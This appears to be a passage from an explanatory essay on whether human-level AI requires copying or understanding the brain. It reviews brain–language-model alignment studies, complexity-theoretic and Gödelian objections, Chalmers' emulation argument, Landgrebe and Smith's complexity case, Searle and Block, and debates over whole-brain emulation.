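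Researchers also learned from animals how to train a system by reward. In the simplest version, the system keeps an estimate V of the reward it expects, and corrects it after receiving the actual reward r:

new V = V + α(r − V)

Here α sets how fast the system learns. If the estimate V is 2, the reward r is 5 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.3. The difference r − V is a reward-prediction error, and neurons that release dopamine broadcast a similar signal in the brain.

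Today's language models have a weaker link to the brain. They depend on attention, a mechanism that selects which parts of a text matter to each other. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, describe this as only "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. They also complain that AI often relies on decades-old neuroscience. In all these cases, engineers took a general principle from partial knowledge of the brain and left out nearly everything else. This is good evidence that neuroscience can help AI, but not that AI has to reproduce a brain.

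### How current systems differ from brains

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, a training program calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error, then adjusts the connections to reduce it. Brains learn in several ways and at different speeds. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can store an episode after one or a few exposures, while the cortex slowly learns patterns across many episodes. Dopamine and other chemicals influence whether and how much each region learns.

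Language models also need far more text than any child hears. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so one training run uses as much energy as about 14,000 brains do over that time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one trained model can serve millions of people and the brain's figure omits the energy that went into evolution. One reason computers use more energy is that they store information in one place and process it in another, and moving it between them takes more energy than the arithmetic. In the brain, neurons and synapses both store and process information.

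Most AI systems also stop learning when their training ends. A doctor can learn from every patient, but a program that analyses medical images usually stays the same until its developers retrain it.

Despite these differences, AI systems have matched or surpassed people at some tasks, so copying the brain was clearly not necessary for those tasks. A defender of claim 2 can still argue that it is necessary for the remaining abilities, or for having all of them in one system. This position is weaker than the original claim because the defender now has to explain why the remaining abilities are different.

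### Do language models resemble the brain anyway?

Another possible defence is that successful systems have become brain-like without anyone planning it. Researchers test for this by giving people and a language model the same words. They record the people's brain activity and fit a formula that predicts it from the activity inside the model. An alignment score measures how closely the predictions match the recordings.

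*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (2025) compared language models with brain recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. The models' early layers best matched early brain responses, and their deeper layers best matched later ones. Both transformers, the usual design for language models, and recurrent networks, which process a text step by step and carry information forward, showed this pattern. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain data, and found that better-performing models tended to match the data more closely. Ismayilzada and Beaty (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, extended the comparison to 170 people who were thinking of unusual uses for objects, and found higher alignment where ideas were more original.

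It is less clear that greater ability comes from greater resemblance. A larger model gives researchers more numbers for their formula, which can improve the predictions even if the model has learned nothing relevant. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study that corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), which used data from nine people, alignment improved as models grew to about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) but changed little between 3 billion and 14 billion.

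*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports a more direct experiment. The researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models became worse at tasks involving grammar and meaning, and the researchers concluded that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. But the training may have damaged information about language that any good model needs, whether or not it works like a brain. That damage could have caused both the poor alignment and the poor performance.

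*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) supports this more cautious reading. Models predicted brain activity in all three languages tested, but the pattern did not suggest that models and brains carry out matching computations. A simpler explanation is that both represent word meanings in related ways. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter standard, under which a model's internal activity could differ from a person's brain activity no more than one person's differs from another's.

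Even a model that passed would not support claim 2 if its developers had trained it on text, because it would have come to resemble the brain by learning to do similar things, without anyone mapping or understanding a brain.

### The case for brain-like design

NeuroAI is the research programme that tries to improve AI with ideas from neuroscience. Its supporters argue that language is a misleading guide to progress because it is only a small and recent part of what brains do. In 2022, Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a real animal's. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. Like Good with his lizard, they reasoned that perceiving and moving took far longer to evolve than abstract thought, so matching animals would be most of the work.

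Developers have largely worked in the opposite order. By 2026, as Zador and colleagues acknowledge, language models could pass professional exams, write working software and solve open problems in mathematics, but no robot could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Comparing the two papers shows which of AI's weaknesses have shrunk.

| Weakness | 2022 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Surprisingly coherent conversation, but trouble with cause and effect and physical common sense | Impressively robust, even with ambiguous or unusual requests |
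| New situations | Small changes to a video game could cause complete failure | Much better in language and improving in images and sound, but still fragile in driving and robotics |
| Movement | Far below animals, even in simulation | Robots that learn to walk on natural terrain and drones that race at champion level, but poor handling of unfamiliar objects |
| Energy for training | Over 1 gigawatt-hour for GPT-3 | About 50 gigawatt-hours for a leading model |

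Language systems improved without becoming more like brains. The energy gap widened, but inefficiency affects who can afford to build a system more than what the system can do. Movement remains the best evidence for the NeuroAI case. How much movement matters depends on how human-level intelligence is defined. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, leaves out physical skills.

The failure to keep learning is harder to dismiss, because adults need to learn in almost any job. Zador and colleagues regard giving a model very long texts or external stores of information as a workaround that leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged. They propose memory systems that learn at different speeds, as the hippocampus and cortex do. They also want engineers to design a robot's body and control system together, just as animals' bodies and nervous systems evolved together.

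These ideas may well be useful. The 2026 paper predicts that scaling up current systems is unlikely to close the gaps on its own. However, it comes from people who want more investment in NeuroAI, and some of the gaps in the 2022 paper have narrowed. If the prediction is right, AI will need new designs. Some could come from neuroscience, but a system with fast and slow memory would be far from a copy of the brain.

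### Is human behaviour too hard to learn from examples?

Van Rooij and colleagues challenge the main alternative to copying the brain, which is to learn human-like intelligence from data. They claim to have proved that this is computationally intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but would take an impossible amount of time or other resources. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰, and faster computers make little difference.

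They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of situations and human behaviours, drawn from a probability distribution D. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that responds to situations slightly more like a human than chance would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

In this formula, s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in s. The number n measures the complexity of situations, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as n grows. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. Dr Ingenia only needs some reasonable probability of finding such a program.

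The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. The task is to determine, from examples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, whether a short, efficient program predicts every output correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

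1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the outputs as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat the process enough times to make a misleading result unlikely.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, none does.

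The fast learning method would make it possible to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so the method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that may look human but will make countless errors under rigorous testing.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a gap in step 2. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and the scenes people respond to have the regular structure of natural images. A method could learn these patterns and still fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. The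 proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce, which computer scientists already knew.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion in another case. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The reasoning would then imply that no machine could feasibly learn to label those pictures, but neural networks have been doing so since 2012. They succeeded partly because convolutional networks have a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others.

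To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They might focus on cases where people carry out complicated algorithms, whose results can be very hard to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and notes that learning may be easier if the data include the steps they write down. He does not claim to have proved that human-like intelligence is learnable, so the question remains open.

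Even a repaired proof would not establish claim 2, because it would cover only attempts to learn human behaviour from examples. Evolution produced human intelligence without any such examples.

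## Is there a reason in principle why a machine could not reproduce the brain?

Copying the brain might be one route to human-level intelligence, even if it is not the only one. Some critics think no machine could ever copy the brain. If they are right, and claim 2 of the common argument is also true, machines will never match human intelligence.

Chalmers defends the opposite view with what he calls the emulation argument:

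1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be human-level AI before long unless something prevents it. His first premise is that the brain is a machine, by which he means a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. A heart is a machine in this sense, although nobody designed it, and biology suggests that the brain is one too. His second premise is that we will be able to emulate the brain, which he bases on the claim that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The third premise, that a brain emulation would be AI, is true almost by definition, because an emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour and Chalmers counts anything that does so as AI.

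Sandberg and Bostrom base the second premise on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical process can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. If the brain's activity is a computation, a computer with enough memory could in principle reproduce it. But the thesis is a conjecture and, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, it does not guarantee that the computation is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues claimed that learning human behaviour from examples is intractable, and emulating a brain could be too.

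### Is the brain more than a machine?

One can deny the first premise by holding, as Descartes did, that the mind is not physical but still influences the brain. If something outside physics made neurons fire, a model with only physical causes would leave it out and might behave differently from the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong form. Even if consciousness affects behaviour, he sees little reason to think that a machine could not emulate its effects. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

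In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas offered a different reason, which the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed. It relies on a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. A computer program that prints mathematical proofs works the same way, so the theorem applies to it too.

Let F be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G which in effect states that F cannot prove G. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

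1. Suppose F proves G. F can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that it has proved G. But that is the opposite of what G states, so F has contradicted itself.
2. If F is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, it therefore cannot prove G.
3. This is exactly what G states, so G is true.

Lucas used this result to argue that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind:

1. Suppose a machine has exactly the same mathematical abilities as a human mathematician, and F is the formal system that describes what it can prove.
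2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. She can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so their abilities are not the same after all.

The standard reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and there is no reason to think a person would do better with a system that described all her own mathematical thinking, which might take billions of rules to write down. People can also be wrong about consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Since human mathematicians make mistakes,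 a system that accurately described one might not be consistent, and then Gödel's theorem would not limit what it could prove.

Penrose objected that mathematicians do not rely on rules too complicated to understand, because they can break every proof into obvious steps. But a step can be obvious even if the brain process that makes it seem obvious is far too complicated for anyone to understand. People recognise a friend's face at once, for example, without knowing how they do it.

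Penrose concluded that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers thinks the arguments from Gödel's theorem fail, but he adds that AI would still be possible if they succeeded. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, so engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same quantum processes. The emulation argument doesn't require AI to be a classical computer, or even a computer. However, researchers generally plan to run brain emulations on ordinary computers, and those emulations would fail if Penrose were right.

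Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, raised a related objection, arguing that people can do more than any Turing machine, that AI cannot, and that a Turing-level system can never create one above its own level. In his reply to critics, Chalmers answers that if the brain does use processes beyond a Turing machine, they exist in nature and an artificial system could use them too. An ordinary computer might even help build such a system by directing equipment that manipulates those processes. And if people are at the Turing level, he argues, that level already includes a huge range of intelligence, from mice to Einstein, and there is no reason to think that Einstein was at the top.

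### Thinking without explicit rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers at the time were writing programs that reasoned by applying logical rules to symbols. Landgrebe and Smith summarise his objection as the claim that human mental processes do not follow a logical pattern. The logical form in which people express their thoughts is only the end product of a small part of what goes on in their minds. A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without consulting rules about angles and speeds.

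Dreyfus may well have been right about the programs of his day, but the rules in a brain emulation would describe how neurons respond to their inputs, not how people reason. A weather forecasting program likewise follows explicit rules about pressure and temperature, which does not imply that the air follows instructions. Chalmers replies that even if the brain does not manipulate symbols by rules, it may still be a mechanism that relies on simpler processes, such as those in networks of neurons. People could then build artificial systems that use the same kind of process. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's language models, do not depend on programmers writing down the rules of thought.

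### Is the brain too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith think that Dreyfus reached the right conclusion without the right argument. They want to replace his philosophical case with a mathematical one. The foreword to their first edition sets it out in steps, which come to this:

1. Artificial general intelligence requires technology at least comparable in intelligence to human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
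3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. No such model is possible for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible.

The second edition keeps this core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics. Landgrebe and Smith assume that complex systems obey the laws of physics, and they do not appeal to a soul or to unknown forces. But they deny that anyone can use the laws of physics to predict what such systems will do. They say that the brain is not a machine, but they use "machine" only for things that engineers have designed. Their real dispute is therefore with Chalmers's second premise.

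By a complex system they mean more than a complicated one. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the first edition, lists the seven features they give:

- The system's elements and boundaries change over time, and new kinds of element can appear.
- Different kinds of element interact in different ways, and an element can change its role.
- Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- Averaging over the system's possible states does not predict the path it will take.
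- A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- What counts as part of the system, and what as its surroundings, keeps changing.
- Small differences in the starting state can lead to large differences later.

The weather and the stock market are standard examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the same obstacles apply to the brain, and that overcoming them would take a mathematical advance even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. They compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine and say that engineers will never match the general cognitive performance of a crow.

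The claim that no adequate model is possible has attracted the most criticism. Rapaport supports his point about the limits of current techniques by quoting their references to "existing" mathematics and "our inability" to model complex systems. He also objects that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. If so, the fourth step is true by definition, but they still have to show that the brain fits the definition, which is the point in dispute.

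Simon agrees that exact solutions are usually out of reach and that good approximations can require a lot of resources. But he doubts that good approximations are impossible in principle, and cites NASA's recent successes with the DART and OSIRIS-REx missions to asteroids. This is not his best example, because Landgrebe and Smith already accept that the solar system is one of the few natural systems that simple models approximate well, and a brain is much more like the weather than like an orbiting asteroid.

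His objection to the third step is stronger. He distinguishes between copying a particular system and producing another system of the same type. No model can predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Similarly, it may be possible to build something that thinks as people do, which is all that human-level AI requires, even if no one can predict what a particular person will do next Tuesday. Rapaport, who also thinks that an imperfect model may be enough, gives the example of self-driving cars. Human drivers are not perfectly reliable, so a self-driving car could be better than they are if it had fewer serious accidents in total, even if some were of a kind that people never have.

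Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never demanded a perfect emulation. They think even an imperfect one is impossible, because mathematics describes regularities and a complex system is irregular. For example, a parrot can solve an unfamiliar problem without trial and error, and nobody has a mathematical model of how it does this, let alone of how people do. That is a fair description of how little neuroscientists understand, but it does not show that the parrot's brain cannot be modelled. They also assume that a modeller has to capture the parrot's intelligence in equations. An emulation would instead model how each neuron responds to its inputs and compute what billions of them do together.

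A defender could make the weaker claim that intelligence depends on the brain's complexity and that no computer could be complex in the same way. Simon replies that computers already run programs with many of the seven features. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square on a grid switches on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours, and the resulting patterns can be extremely intricate. Neural networks also show some of the features while learning. If no program qualifies, he adds, researchers can also grow and program neural organoids, which are clusters of living nerve cells.

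Landgrebe and Smith respond that such programs only produce output that resembles the output of a complex system. But if intelligence is a matter of behaviour, human-level AI requires only a close enough resemblance. They would say that the resemblance breaks down in new situations, which they see as the test of intelligence. Researchers can test that prediction by giving machines unfamiliar problems, but it is not a mathematical proof that machines must fail at them.

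### Chaos and noise

The last of the seven features, chaos, is also a separate objection to copying any particular brain, because tiny errors in the copy would grow. If an error begins at size ε and doubles every d seconds, its size after t seconds is:

error(t) = ε × 2^(t/d)

Suppose the error in a brain model doubles every tenth of a second and starts at a millionth of the size of the brain's normal activity. After two seconds, it has doubled 20 times and is about as large as the activity itself. The error cannot keep growing at this rate, because the brain's activity has limits, but by then the model no longer tracks the brain. Measuring the brain a thousand times more accurately would postpone this by only one second.

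Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, which is one reason they do not ask for an exact copy. Simon considers it debatable how chaotic a healthy brain is, and it may instead operate near the boundary between order and chaos.

Under the 2008 roadmap's softer standard, a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so a copy does not have to follow the same sequence of activity as the original. One source of this noise is that a synapse does not release its chemicals every time a spike arrives. If someone could restart a brain twice from the same state, the noise would send it along two different paths, and chaos would drive them further apart. Yet people still remember their names and speak their own language, so these abilities cannot depend on one exact sequence of events.

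This is a good answer to the demand for exact prediction, but small errors are not always harmless. Errors add up when they are all in the same direction, whereas random ones tend to cancel out. If each step adds an error of 1 unit in a random direction, a quantity in the model will typically be about 100 units off after 10,000 steps. If each step adds an error of only a tenth of a unit but always in the same direction, the quantity will be 1,000 units off. A model neuron that is slightly too excitable might therefore make the model less accurate than an erratic one would, unless something else in the model corrects it. The softer standard also assumes that modellers can leave out detail below some level without changing what happens above it, and philosophers disagree about whether this is true of the brain.

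Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, questions whether noise can be dismissed so easily. He suggests that the brain's randomness may be too wild to emulate completely, and that emulation may need analogue hardware, which works with continuously varying quantities instead of digits. He treats both as questions that attempts at emulation could help answer. He also argues that even a successful copy of a specific person would diverge from the original over time. That matters to someone who hopes to survive death as a copy, though Simon points out that people also change during their lives without becoming someone else. It matters much less for AI, because a copy that diverged could be just as intelligent.

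### Would a copy have a mind?

According to the remaining objections, someone might emulate a brain, but the result would not think. The best known is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man runs the program without understanding Chinese.

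Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, which as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle also applied the argument to brain emulation, imagining that the man operates a network of water pipes and valves that matches the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. The network gives the right answers, but Searle thought that neither the man, nor the pipes, nor the two together would understand Chinese.

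The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a jukebox. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. It would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, because nothing inside it would correspond to what happens in a brain.

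In another thought experiment, closer to emulation, Block imagined the people of China using radios to act as neurons, each signalling to others according to simple rules. He doubted that this system would have experiences, even if it worked like a brain. China has only about one person for every 60 neurons in a human brain, but his doubt does not depend on the number of people.

More recently, the neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued that consciousness may depend on being alive. The same computer program can run on many different machines, but Seth doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is made of in this way. Neurons have to keep themselves alive, and the brain's most basic task is to regulate a living body. If consciousness arises from these processes, a computer model of the brain might not experience anything, just as a computer model of a storm does not produce rain.

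Chalmers disagrees with Searle and Block. He thinks a system that duplicated the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs would also duplicate the important aspects of the mind. But his emulation argument does not depend on this claim, because he defines intelligence in terms of behaviour. Searle and Block both assume that behaviour in their examples, since Searle's man gives answers as good as a native speaker's and Block's machine talks sensibly. Seth allows that a machine could be intelligent without being conscious.

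A biological view of the mind could still challenge the second premise. If the chemistry that keeps neurons alive or signals from the rest of the body also affect when neurons fire, an emulation that left them out would behave differently from a brain. Some critics thought AI would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers replies that engineers could give it a robotic body or simulate its physical and social surroundings along with its brain. This would take more computing power but no new principle.

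Whether an emulation would be conscious matters a great deal to anyone deciding how to treat it or whether to become one, but it does not affect how its performance compares with a person's. Mathematicians can check a machine's proof, and doctors can test a drug it designed, without knowing whether it understood what it was doing. If Searle is right, a machine could surpass people at every intellectual task without understanding any of them.

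## Does copying a brain require understanding how it works?

Claim 3 of the common argument is that reproducing the brain requires an explanation of how its parts together produce thought, memory and behaviour. But people can copy some things without understanding them. A typist can copy a novel in a language she doesn't speak, as long as she recognises the letters and can tell a comma from a speck of dirt. A working copy of a brain would be far harder to make, and it might require any of four kinds of knowledge:

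- Component knowledge: what the brain's parts are, and the local rules by which each responds to its inputs.
- Translation rules: how to turn images of a preserved brain into numbers for a model, such as the strength of each synapse.
- Guiding theory: enough of an idea of how brains work to decide which data to collect and to test the result.
- Whole-system understanding: how the parts together produce what the brain does.

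Claim 3 is true only if copying a brain requires whole-system understanding. If the other three kinds of knowledge are enough, a brain could be copied before anyone has that understanding.

### A database and local rules

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise in their 2008 roadmap that an emulation needs a database of all the necessary low-level information about a brain, plus the local rules that change the brain's state from moment to moment. They distinguish why a piece of cortex is organised a certain way from what that organisation is and how it responds to signals. They suggest that researchers could determine the organisation and responses of the entire brain without learning how it produces intelligence or consciousness.

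A network of three threshold units, A, B and C, shows how this could work. Each unit switches on if its input reaches 1. A connects to B, B to C, and C back to A, all with a weight of 1. If only A is on at the start, only B is on at the next step, then only C, then only A again. The network's activity repeats every three steps, although the rule for each unit doesn't specify a repeating pattern. Someone could type in the connections and the rule, run the program and get this pattern without having expected it.

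Sandberg and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to the brain. Suppose rhythmic firing turns out to be important for joining concepts. An accurate model of the neurons and their connections will produce the rhythm, even if the model's builders don't know what the rhythm does.

However, Sandberg and Bostrom add that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and they need to know something about the brain's large-scale behaviour to test the model. For example, one of the roadmap's early goals is an emulation that produces activity typical of deep sleep or wakefulness. To check this, researchers must know what such activity looks like in a real brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a successful project to involve a broad understanding of many low-level processes, but to fall far short of a full explanation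 of the mind. They therefore hypothesise that copying a brain requires knowledge of its components, translation rules and guiding theory.

### Trading understanding for computing power

How much we must understand to model a brain also depends on the model's level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom consider levels from quantum interactions between molecules to abstract information processing. They expect the understanding required to rise steeply as a model becomes more abstract, while the computing power required falls.

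A more abstract model of a system takes less computing power to run but more understanding to write. For example, to model a pocket calculator atom by atom, a programmer needs basic physics, the position of every atom and an impossibly large computer. A model of the calculator's circuits needs much less computing power, but the programmer has to know how transistors behave. The most abstract model is a one-line program that adds two numbers. Any computer can run it, but the programmer has to know that the calculator does arithmetic.

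The same is true of the brain. Scientists understand the basic mechanics of molecules well. The electrical behaviour of cell membranes is more complicated, and what each brain region computes is probably more complicated still. A low-level model needs enormous quantities of simple information, such as the positions and types of molecules, while a high-level model needs a smaller amount of very complex information, such as the content of a person's thoughts.

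Researchers who don't know which details matter can include more of them. For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may need more detail than later ones. But substituting detail for understanding takes a lot of work, because researchers have to measure each extra detail as well as compute it. Detailed models also tend to have many adjustable numbers, and if the measurements don't determine their values, the modeller has to find them some other way.

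### From images to a working model

The most obvious gap in researchers' knowledge is much more basic than how thought works. Electron microscopes can show which neurons connect, but they reveal little about the molecules that help determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. These include the neurotransmitter a cell releases, the receptors that detect it, and the ion channels, which are tiny pores that let electric charge in and out of the cell. Working out how neurons and synapses behave from images of their anatomy is called the structure-to-function problem, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as unsolved.

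Recordings from a living brain can fill some of the gaps, but different models may fit the same recordings. Suppose that neuron D receives signals from A and B and fires when their combined strength reaches 4. In every recording, A and B fire together and D fires in response. A weight of 4 for A and 0 for B would explain this, and so would 3 and 1, or 2 and 2. But if A fired alone, D would fire only in the first model.

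Researchers could rule out some of these models by activating A alone, for example with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that brain emulation needs this kind of experiment because observing neurons alone often doesn't determine how a model should be set up. They also report that data sets combining structure and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare. They expect wiring maps of larger brains to become feasible long before anyone can record most of the individual cells, so the need for reliable translation rules will grow.

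The theory needed to guide the copying is also incomplete. *Everything and More* points out that Sandberg and Bostrom ask for a model with all the brain's relevant properties, but which properties are relevant depends on one's theory of the mind. Copying a brain is a huge but well-defined engineering task if the connections between neurons determine everything important, but the task is much less clear if the chemistry inside and around the cells matters too.

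This does not mean the theory has to come first. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting very complete data on a few small animals, including worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish, and using models to find out which details affect activity or behaviour. If leaving a protein out of a model changes neither, modellers can omit it. Such experiments could show which details are needed for behaviour, but not which are needed for consciousness, because theories of consciousness differ even on what to look for.

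### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves proposed the complexity brake in 2011 to counter the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that AI would surpass people by 2045. Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns. According to The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he expected the 21st century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate when he was writing.

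Allen and Greaves replied that brain science does not progress like this. Breakthroughs come at unpredictable times, and new ideas sometimes force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled. As researchers go deeper, they need more specialised knowledge and have to expand their theories further. For example, the closer they look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

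Such a brake slows progress overall only if the work grows faster than scientists' methods improve. Suppose that each level of understanding takes three times as much work as the last, while better tools double scientists' speed from one level to the next. Each level will then take one and a half times as long as the one before. If each level takes only one and a half times as much work, it will take three-quarters as long, and progress will accelerate. Allen and Greaves had good historical reasons to doubt a smooth acceleration, but they did not measure how fast the work grows or how fast the tools improve.

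It is also unclear which kind of knowledge their argument is about. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that nobody could create the necessary software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, which sounds like whole-system understanding. But AI Impacts summarises their objection to duplicating a brain as a need for component knowledge, since even good scans would be useless without knowing how the parts behave.

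Their comparison with a bird has the same ambiguity. To simulate a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy, a programmer would also need to know how muscles contract, how feathers bend and how air flows around them. She would not need a theory of why wings produce lift, because lift would emerge from the model. Their case against copying is therefore strongest about how the individual parts work. The complexity brake may still apply there, since a greater variety of neurons means more local rules to discover.

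In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not appear to have read the book he was criticising. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he denied ever proposing to simulate an entire brain from the bottom up without knowing how it processes information. He wanted to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how groups of neurons connect, then use those principles to design AI. Both sides thought that progress depended on understanding the brain, but they disagreed about how soon that understanding would come.

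Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than Allen and Greaves thought, because it comes from a genome that compresses to only about 50 million bytes. The genome's small size is a good reason to expect repetition in the brain, but a few simple rules can produce very intricate patterns, as in Conway's Game of Life. The genome also doesn't contain anything a person has learned.

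The economist Robin Hanson agreed that understanding the brain's organisation would probably take a long time, but saw this as a reason to expect emulation to come first. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compared the brain to a program on an old computer. A programmer who wants to use the program on a new computer can try to guess how it works and write a new version, or she can write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one and run the original program without knowing how it works.

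In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee objected that computers are a special case because people designed them, which makes them easy for other computers to simulate. Brains are natural systems, and Lee thought computers were bad at simulating many of those. One of his examples was proteins, which biologists know a great deal about.

Lee identified a real weakness in Hanson's comparison. Someone writing an emulator can look up what each of the old processor's instructions does, but nobody has a manual for neurons. Lee's protein example is less convincing now, because AI systems such as AlphaFold have become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins. They do this by learning from known examples instead of modeling each step of the folding. But this is success at simulation, not emulation, so it does not show that a computer could reproduce the internal workings of a brain.

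### Is the brain too complex to understand itself?

A saying usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh is that if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. In other words, a brain is always more complex than anything it can understand. A cleverer species might understand more complicated things, but its own brain would be more complicated too.

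One version of this is provable. A memory made of n switches has 2ⁿ possible states, so one with 10 switches has 1,024. Recording which state it is in takes all 10 switches and leaves none for doing anything with the record. Likewise, no brain could store a complete description of its own current state and still have room to think about it.

But understanding something rarely requires such a description. A physicist can explain why heating a gas raises its pressure without knowing where each molecule is. People can also divide up the work and store information outside their heads. No engineer remembers the position of each of the billions of transistors in a modern computer chip, but teams of engineers understand such chips well enough to design the next one. They group transistors into circuits and circuits into larger units, and think about one level at a time.

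The brain might not divide up so neatly. If it has no explanation much shorter than a list of its parts and their interactions, no one may ever understand it the way engineers understand a chip. But this doesn't follow from the fact that the investigators have brains. The comparison between K and C isn't the main obstacle at present either, because people have yet to emulate even a worm with 302 neurons. Even if the saying were true, it wouldn't rule out copying, since no one has to understand the whole brain to make a copy from parts and local rules.

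### Copying a microprocessor

The MOS 6502 is a microprocessor, a chip that carries out a computer's instructions. It ran several famous early home computers, including the Apple I. Its designers laid it out by hand, and *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* reports that the original paper designs are long gone. This makes the chip a good test of whether people can copy an information-processing system from images of its structure.

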